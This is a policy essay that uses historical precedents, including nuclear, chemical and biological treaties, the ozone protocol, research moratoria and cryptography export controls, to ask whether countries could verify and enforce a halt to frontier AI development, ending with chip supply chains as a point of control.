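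The main restriction on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which nearly every country has joined. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five members that had tested one before 1967 may keep theirs but must negotiate towards disarmament. All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Enforcement focuses on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the required isotope, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. Reaching that level takes large numbers of centrifuges, while making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to extract it from the spent fuel. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each country's records of its nuclear material against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras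 to detect tampering between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

The last step, turning the material into a warhead, would be much harder to police. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as tests of conventional explosives, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Controlling the material lets inspectors watch a few large industrial plants instead.

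*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that although a civil nuclear programme spreads the skills needed to build weapons, it also makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. The paper calls the fear that reactors would lead to bombs partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because that fear led governments to create much of this pressure.

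Security guarantees reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programs. A guarantee helps only while the protected country trusts it. SIPRI reports that in 2025 several European states, including Germany, showed interest in French and British nuclear protection to supplement America's.

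North Korea is the NPT's clearest failure. It joined the treaty in December 1985, and its full inspection agreement took effect in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Inspectors soon found discrepancies that suggested undeclared plutonium, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. That December, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disrupted its surveillance equipment and expelled its inspectors. It announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

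North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and now has perhaps 60 warheads. The United Nations does not recognise the country's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but that has made little practical difference. Inspection had worked fairly well, since other governments had more than ten years' warning. However, they had no response that could stop North Korea without risking a war in which its artillery could shell Seoul.

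The wider system of nuclear arms control is now under strain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and in May the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. Yet no new country has tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

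The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while beginning a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, put its total staff at about 70,000. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he said that about 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, which had a civilian cover, and about 15,000 at military institutes. These figures come from one insider, but even a programme half that size would have been enormous.

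Other countries had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and without inspections the United States could not disprove this. Conclusive evidence came from people who had worked in the programme, starting with a defector in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

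Inspections might also have protected countries from false accusations. From 1949 the Soviet Union repeatedly accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War. Milton Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), describes them all as fabrications.

Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheating and could expose its defences against biological attack and drug companies' trade secrets. The convention has still had some effect, because no country now openly has a biological weapons programme.

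The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger checks. Members declare their stocks, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch them destroy the weapons. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. A member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none has done so. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which completed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons worldwide.

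Members have also broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The British government says Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England, the following year.

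Inspections can therefore confirm that a country has destroyed the thousands of tonnes it declared, but they may miss the small amount needed for an assassination. The two conventions are an imperfect test of the value of inspections, because biological weapons are harder to monitor in any case. A laboratory can keep a few vials of a microbe and grow more later. Still, nobody has found a violation of the chemical treaty anywhere near the size of the Soviet biological programme.

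### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring.

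The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members tightened the rule as the evidence improved. Industrial countries stopped almost all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund to help them switch.

Members also agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out had fewer possible trading partners as more countries joined. Every country eventually ratified the treaty.

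Substitutes made the ban on CFCs affordable. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation but supported international limits from 1986, before it had replacements ready for every use. The prospect of a ban gave chemical companies a reason to develop replacements, since customers would otherwise have kept buying the cheaper CFCs. Some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut those as well.

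Countries report their own production, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. CFC-11, one of the main gases, lasts about 50 years, so once production stops, its concentration should fall at a predictable rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

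Another team combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese companies that used CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

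The Chinese government said the group had exaggerated the problem, but it inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions were back to about their level before the increase. The producers had operated for roughly six years. This did limited harm to the ozone layer, but six years would be a very long time for a secret AI project to go undetected.

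The Montreal Protocol has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### American nuclear power

The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power plants without banning them. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes the shortfall to regulators who kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical.

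A utility building a nuclear plant needed a government licence and had to borrow billions of dollars before it could sell any electricity. If regulators changed the safety rules during construction, engineers had to redo finished work while the interest mounted. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to more changes and more local opposition. Decades later, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion instead of the expected $14 billion.

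Regulation was probably not the only cause. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and many of those orders came before the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had done much. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance. Utilities could also use coal, and later gas, instead.

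AI Impacts cites this history to argue that a long halt to AI would not need a world police state. The United States stifled its nuclear power industry through ordinary institutions while the rest of the economy kept growing. But the restriction worked only at home. France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors, and China is now building more of them than any other country. A similar burden on American AI companies could stop expensive projects that depend on private investors, but it would not bind a foreign government.

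### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why countries seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are so expensive that both sides would usually be better off keeping the same balance of power without the weapons. A country could remove the fear that it will cheat by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that countries often refuse because inspectors would also learn things that help an enemy.

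In one model of arms control, one state could arm and another wants to prevent it. For a deal to work, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

The first requirement depends on the following quantities:

- *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period.
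- *τ* is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is the benefit from the deal that the cheater would lose if caught.
- *G* is what the cheater would gain from having the weapon.
- *k* is the cost of trying.

Leaving out a small discount for future gains and losses, cheating does not pay if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors need to detect about 11% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance is 30%, they need to detect about 57%. If any inspection good enough to catch more than 40% would also reveal how to destroy the inspected country's defences, a deal is possible only for the weapon with the 10% chance of success.

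Iraq in the 1990s fits this account well. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. It resisted most at the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and at the office that ran his personal security, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

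The treaties that succeeded mostly avoided this problem. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside the shipyard. They never limited armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspections would show how weak its forces had become, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1970s, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos without inspections.

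Better inspection methods can also help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections, including the use of a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Under the treaty, signed in 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, saying that a new Russian missile violated it.

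Iran's current dispute with the IAEA looks like another example of the same problem. Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November 2026 that inspection talks could not proceed under the threat of further attacks, and that it worried others might misuse information about its programme. Iran may also have something to hide, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more.

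Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board voted 23–3 in September to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action by the council. After the board referred Iran in 2006, the council eventually imposed sanctions.

Dodge (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that American idealism about arms control has produced a century of agreements that put the United States at a disadvantage. Soviet behaviour under the biological weapons treaty supports this view. But the treaties on battleships and missile silos did not depend on trust, because each side could see for itself what the other was building.

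### Treaties that enforce themselves

There is no world police force to make countries obey a treaty, and any country can refuse to join. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing. Each country has to be better off in the treaty than outside it, and the members must be willing to carry out their threats against any country that leaves or cheats.

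The Montreal Protocol met this test partly because its benefits far exceeded its costs. Barrett cites American government estimates that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If no other country acted, the United States would still gain an estimated $1,363 billion for the same cost. Its government therefore had a reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did.

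Poorer countries with less skin cancer and a growing demand for refrigerators had weaker reasons to join. The restrictions on trade gave them a stronger one. Suppose a country gains 10 units by staying out and making CFCs, but loses 0.2 units of trade for every member of the treaty. It stays out when there are 30 members, because it loses only 6 units, but joins when there are 60, because it would lose 12. Its joining then increases the loss for every country still outside. The threat to cut off trade was believable because doing so protected members' own chemical companies from cheaper competitors.

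A treaty on AI could use trade in the same way, though it would be harder to make self-enforcing. Governments disagree about the danger, and many expect to gain from better AI, so few would halt development regardless of what others did. A breach could also do more harm, because one successful project could be enough to create superintelligence, whereas a small country that kept making CFCs would have damaged the ozone layer only slightly.

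### Is restraint possible only for useless technologies?

One could object that countries give up only technologies they do not need. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons do little against well-equipped troops, CFCs had substitutes, and American utilities could burn coal instead of building nuclear plants.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks this objection owes a lot to hindsight, because people forget abandoned technologies or assume they could never have worked. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the website Verfassungsblog, he lists dozens of technologies that states delayed or abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust",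 and a Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet.

The sceptics are right about some of these cases. Maas accepts that states dropped certain projects because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Others ended because of bureaucratic rivalries, which a government could hardly rely on to stop AI. But in a few cases, concerns about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive.

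Nuclear weapons are a better test because their military value is obvious. South Korea and Taiwan had dangerous neighbours and began work on a bomb, but stopped under American pressure. The Soviet Union evidently saw value in biological weapons too, since it employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. The ban on biological weapons failed to restrain it partly because nobody could check whether it was complying.

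Coe and Vaynman's model also contradicts the simplest form of the objection. In the model, if inspections reveal nothing useful to an enemy, a deal is possible however tempting the weapon is, because monitoring can be made good enough to catch any cheating at once. Even if the monitoring state responded slowly and ineffectively, it would be no worse off than without a deal. This assumes that keeping the deal does not weaken that state, for example by leading it to abandon its own research.

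Usefulness still matters, because a more valuable technology needs closer monitoring and countries lose more by giving it up. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme case from the 1930s. The great powers could have made limits on tanks easy to verify by banning all motor vehicles, but no country would have given up its cars and lorries. A ban on AI would require a similar sacrifice if inspectors could not distinguish dangerous work from ordinary commercial computing.

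The NPT mostly restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb, while the five that it recognised as nuclear powers have kept theirs. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that leading states can keep a powerful technology from spreading, but much weaker evidence that they will give it up themselves, as the United States and China would have to do with frontier AI.

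Maas is cautious about AI for a related reason. States found it easier to abandon projects that took many years, promised an uncertain reward and had no profitable uses along the way, but AI companies can sell each improved model while they work on the next.

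## Has scientific research itself ever been stopped?

Scientists and governments have stopped several kinds of research, mostly in biology and mostly for a short time or within narrow limits. These halts resemble a ban on AI research more than weapons treaties do, because they restricted what people could investigate as well as what they could build. The clearest failure is the American government's attempt to control public research on cryptography, the science of codes. Like much AI research, this research consisted of mathematics and software, which people could copy easily.

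### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what is known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object that the virus's genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put off the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

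By 1973 other researchers had put working antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The 11 signatories, some of whom had invented the methods, were also asking themselves to defer this work. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

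The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months. Many scientists protested, but all observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, also reports no known violations. This evidence covers only open science. The Soviet Union was starting to use genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme at about this time, and nobody outside could check whether its scientists had paused.

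In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the agreement to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Researchers would use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They would still not clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that made harmful products.

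The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, issued detailed rules in July 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on exit (P4). For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria with only about a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory.

Cook-Deegan counts two known breaches of these rules. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich and a colleague in San Francisco cloned rat genes using a piece of carrier DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich had apparently misunderstood the difference between approval and certification. He destroyed the bacteria and cloned the gene again with a certified carrier, which was less safe than the first. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules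 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

The rules also affected commercial competition. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a military laboratory in England for P4 facilities, and the attempt failed. Genentech, a new company, used a gene that its partners had built chemically. The rules were much less strict about such genes, and Genentech announced human insulin first.

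Local politicians went further than NIH for a while. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium in the summer of 1976 and extended it by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that the council then let the work resume under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's. Cambridge Day credits the dispute with the city's later biotechnology boom. Over several years, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

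NIH relaxed its rules as experience showed that the danger was small. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that by 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, points out that some of the safety protocols are still in force in the United States. The moratorium could end quickly because scientists had found practical ways to contain the organisms. AI researchers have no equally simple way to contain a superintelligence.

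### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists make pathogens more dangerous on purpose to learn which natural changes might start a pandemic. This is one kind of gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In response, flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012 for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year.

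The White House announced the next halt in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new federal funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). It only encouraged privately funded laboratories to pause such work. The head of a funding agency could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security.

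Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that it affected 21 publicly funded projects. Ten of them later received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, and the NIH director described the other 11 as "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended. Root's *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (2014) reported some of the restarts only ten weeks after the pause began. A three-year delay can evidently end a project without a permanent ban, but almost half of these projects were exempted.

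Officials also had trouble deciding what the pause covered. In 2016, NIH concluded that the pause did not apply to a project in which the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology built hybrid bat coronaviruses. In a later experiment, mice infected with one hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. Critics call this gain-of-function research, but NIH maintained that it fell outside the official definition.

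NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the funding pause with case-by-case review. According to Reason (2025), the review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* recounts that the day before, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write new rules. The officials took more than 14 months to write them.

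The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published on 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. The seven include making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Scientists who find that their work may meet this definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. They and their institutions can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

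The policy is much broader than the 2014 pause but has the same main weakness: the government cannot use funding conditions to stop a company that takes no federal money. Stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law, according to a footnote in the policy. Purely computational research also remains legal in most cases, even if someone uses software to design a new pathogen.

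### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within days President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. The US Congress never passed one. Most members agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but they were divided over whether to let scientists clone embryos for medical research.

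Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. A company called Clonaid claimed to have done so in 2002 but produced no evidence. The bans probably explain only part of why there are no proven cases. Cloning animals often produces miscarriages and deformities, and few people want a cloned child enough to take that risk.

Demand is stronger for heritable gene editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting person could pass on. Germany made this a crime in 1990, long before anyone could do it well. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly permitted it. The United States blocks it less directly, through a clause that Congress has put in its yearly spending laws since late 2015. The clause stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering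 any application for such a trial.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, by disabling a gene called CCR5, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade this use of embryos but specified no penalty. Several American scientists knew about his plans and did not alert the authorities, which shows that a violation can go unreported even in a small professional community.

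Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. By then a third edited child had been born. China later changed its criminal code so that anyone who implants an edited or cloned embryo can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

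The punishment seems to have deterred others, at least from acting openly. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not announce a pregnancy. Private investors have since become interested, and in 2025 the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. It promised not to start a pregnancy unless its research supported doing so. That year three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

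Patients can also travel to avoid a national ban. In three-person IVF, doctors combine the parents' DNA with a donor egg whose healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) replace the mother's faulty ones. Cook-Deegan warned in 1997 that broad laws against heritable changes might block this treatment, though they were written to prevent a different kind of intervention. Britain legalised it in 2015 for women at risk of passing on serious disease. The United States still prohibits it, but an investigation by the health news site STAT found clinics in less regulated countries routinely selling it to foreign customers.

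A ban on public funding alone is even easier to avoid. For most of the period from the mid-1970s to the 1990s, the US government refused to fund research on ordinary IVF. Private clinics developed the technique anyway, using patients' fees. According to Cook-Deegan, a congressional office concluded in 1988 that this refusal had deprived the government of its most direct way to influence the field.

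### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Synthetic biologists once thought creating one was an interesting goal, partly because mirror-image molecules resist digestion and could be used as long-lasting drugs.

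In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria might also be unable to attack it. If it could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species. The scientists thought that making one would take at least ten years and a large investment. They asked funders not to support the work unless new evidence showed it was safe.

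The group included people who had been working towards mirror life. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had a grant to study how to build a mirror cell and gave up the project after looking into the risks. Scientists have since discussed the warning at a series of international meetings, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Under the American policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research and is therefore ineligible for federal money.

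Researchers still disagree about where to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would help chemists produce mirror-image drugs, but it would also be a step toward making a mirror bacterium. Some researchers want to forbid building one, while others think such an early limit would sacrifice useful medicine to prevent a distant danger.

The proposal not to create mirror bacteria is the closest biological parallel to a ban on superintelligence, because scientists made it before the bacteria existed and because a single success could be irreversible. So far it has been an easy test of restraint, since no company was making money from mirror bacteria and researchers who gave them up could keep working on almost everything else in synthetic biology.

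### Cryptography

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, did almost all of the best American research on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. A year later three researchers at MIT found a practical way to do it, now called RSA after their initials.

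The US government classed cryptography as a munition, so exporting it without permission was a crime. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional society warning that researchers might break the law by presenting such work at international conferences. The cryptographer Martin Hellman presented his group's papers anyway. MIT stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper for a few months, then sent thousands. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's invention but withdrew it after protests. The NSA eventually settled for asking researchers to show it their papers before publication.

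Secrecy would probably only have delayed the discovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out the main ideas by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997, but Americans found the same methods independently within a few years of the British work.

By the 1990s the government was concentrating on software. Americans could use strong encryption within the country, but companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. There are 2⁴⁰ such keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher with about 120 computers found the right one for a test message in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long, far beyond the reach of any computer.

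In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. Printed books were exempt from the export rules, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a later version and turned them back into working software.

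Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need a licence as an arms dealer, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. The full court withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent. In a similar case in 2000, *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that the government may have more freedom to regulate what the code does.

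These cases would make it hard for the United States to ban people from publishing AI algorithms, though the Supreme Court has never settled the question. They offer much less protection to a company that wants to do a large training run, because a training run goes well beyond expressing an idea.

In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption. By then the rules were hurting American companies without keeping encryption from foreigners. A 1999 survey had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shops and banks needed secure connections, so software companies, civil liberties groups and many members of Congress wanted the rules to change.

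The export rules still had some effect. Large companies obeyed them, so for much of the 1990s most people abroad who used an ordinary American web browser got a version with weak encryption. The government could slow the spread of strong encryption in commercial products, but it could not keep people from getting it if they were willing to look for it.

### Would the same methods work on AI companies?

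The halts in biological research relied heavily on public funding. NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA because it paid for most of the research and could stop paying. AI companies do not depend on grants. OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 is roughly equal to NIH's annual budget. To stop private AI research, a government would need a law with serious penalties, like the laws Germany, Britain and China use against human cloning or embryo editing.

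Restraint is possible even when research is privately funded. Cook-Deegan found that privately funded laboratories followed the recombinant DNA guidelines voluntarily. But the biotechnology industry had barely started, and following the rules was a small burden for companies compared with the public anger that an accident might have caused. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that a meeting like Asilomar could resolve disputes in which people had strong economic interests or irreconcilable moral views, both of which are present in the dispute over AI.

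The scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium could reach most of the people able to do the experiments through one letter and one conference. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated in that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But thousands of researchers know the methods and can move to another company or country, and the leading experts disagree about the danger of AI much more than biologists disagree about the danger of mirror bacteria.

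The biological limits were also easier to accept because they were narrow. In 1974 scientists gave up two types of experiment for a few months, and geneticists today can still edit the cells of sick patients. A ban on superintelligence would be narrow in principle, but most of the research that leads towards it also produces better coding assistants. Companies would lose their main source of growth and would have a strong reason to argue that each project fell outside the definition.

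The length of a halt also affects whether scientists will accept it. Cook-Deegan compares the 1974 moratorium to a few slow laps in a motor race and doubts that scientists would have tolerated "a permanent governor on the engine". The bans on human cloning have lasted for decades, but few scientists were eager to break them. A ban on frontier AI would have to hold back people who believe they are close to one of the most valuable inventions in history.

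AI research is in one respect easier to control than cryptography, because a company needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, whereas anyone could run PGP on a home computer. In that respect it is more like nuclear weapons research. The United States has treated the design of nuclear weapons as secret since 1946. Some of those secrets have leaked, but they are of little use without fissile material.

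## Could the computing power used to train AI be controlled?

Governments could probably control the computing power used for the largest AI training runs, because those runs need huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. Smaller runs would be much harder to police, and better training methods keep making the models they produce more capable. So how long a limit on computing power would work depends on how small a cluster of chips inspectors can detect and how fast training methods improve.

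### Where AI chips come from

The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to produce around 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processors with data, and TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins the memory to the processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an AI agreement, argues that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

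Inspectors could count chips most easily at the factory, because the supply chain spreads out afterwards. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro build the chips into servers, which may then pass through distributors and many small resellers before they reach a data centre. However, China is developing its own supply chain, so a system that relied only on TSMC and its suppliers would become less effective over time.

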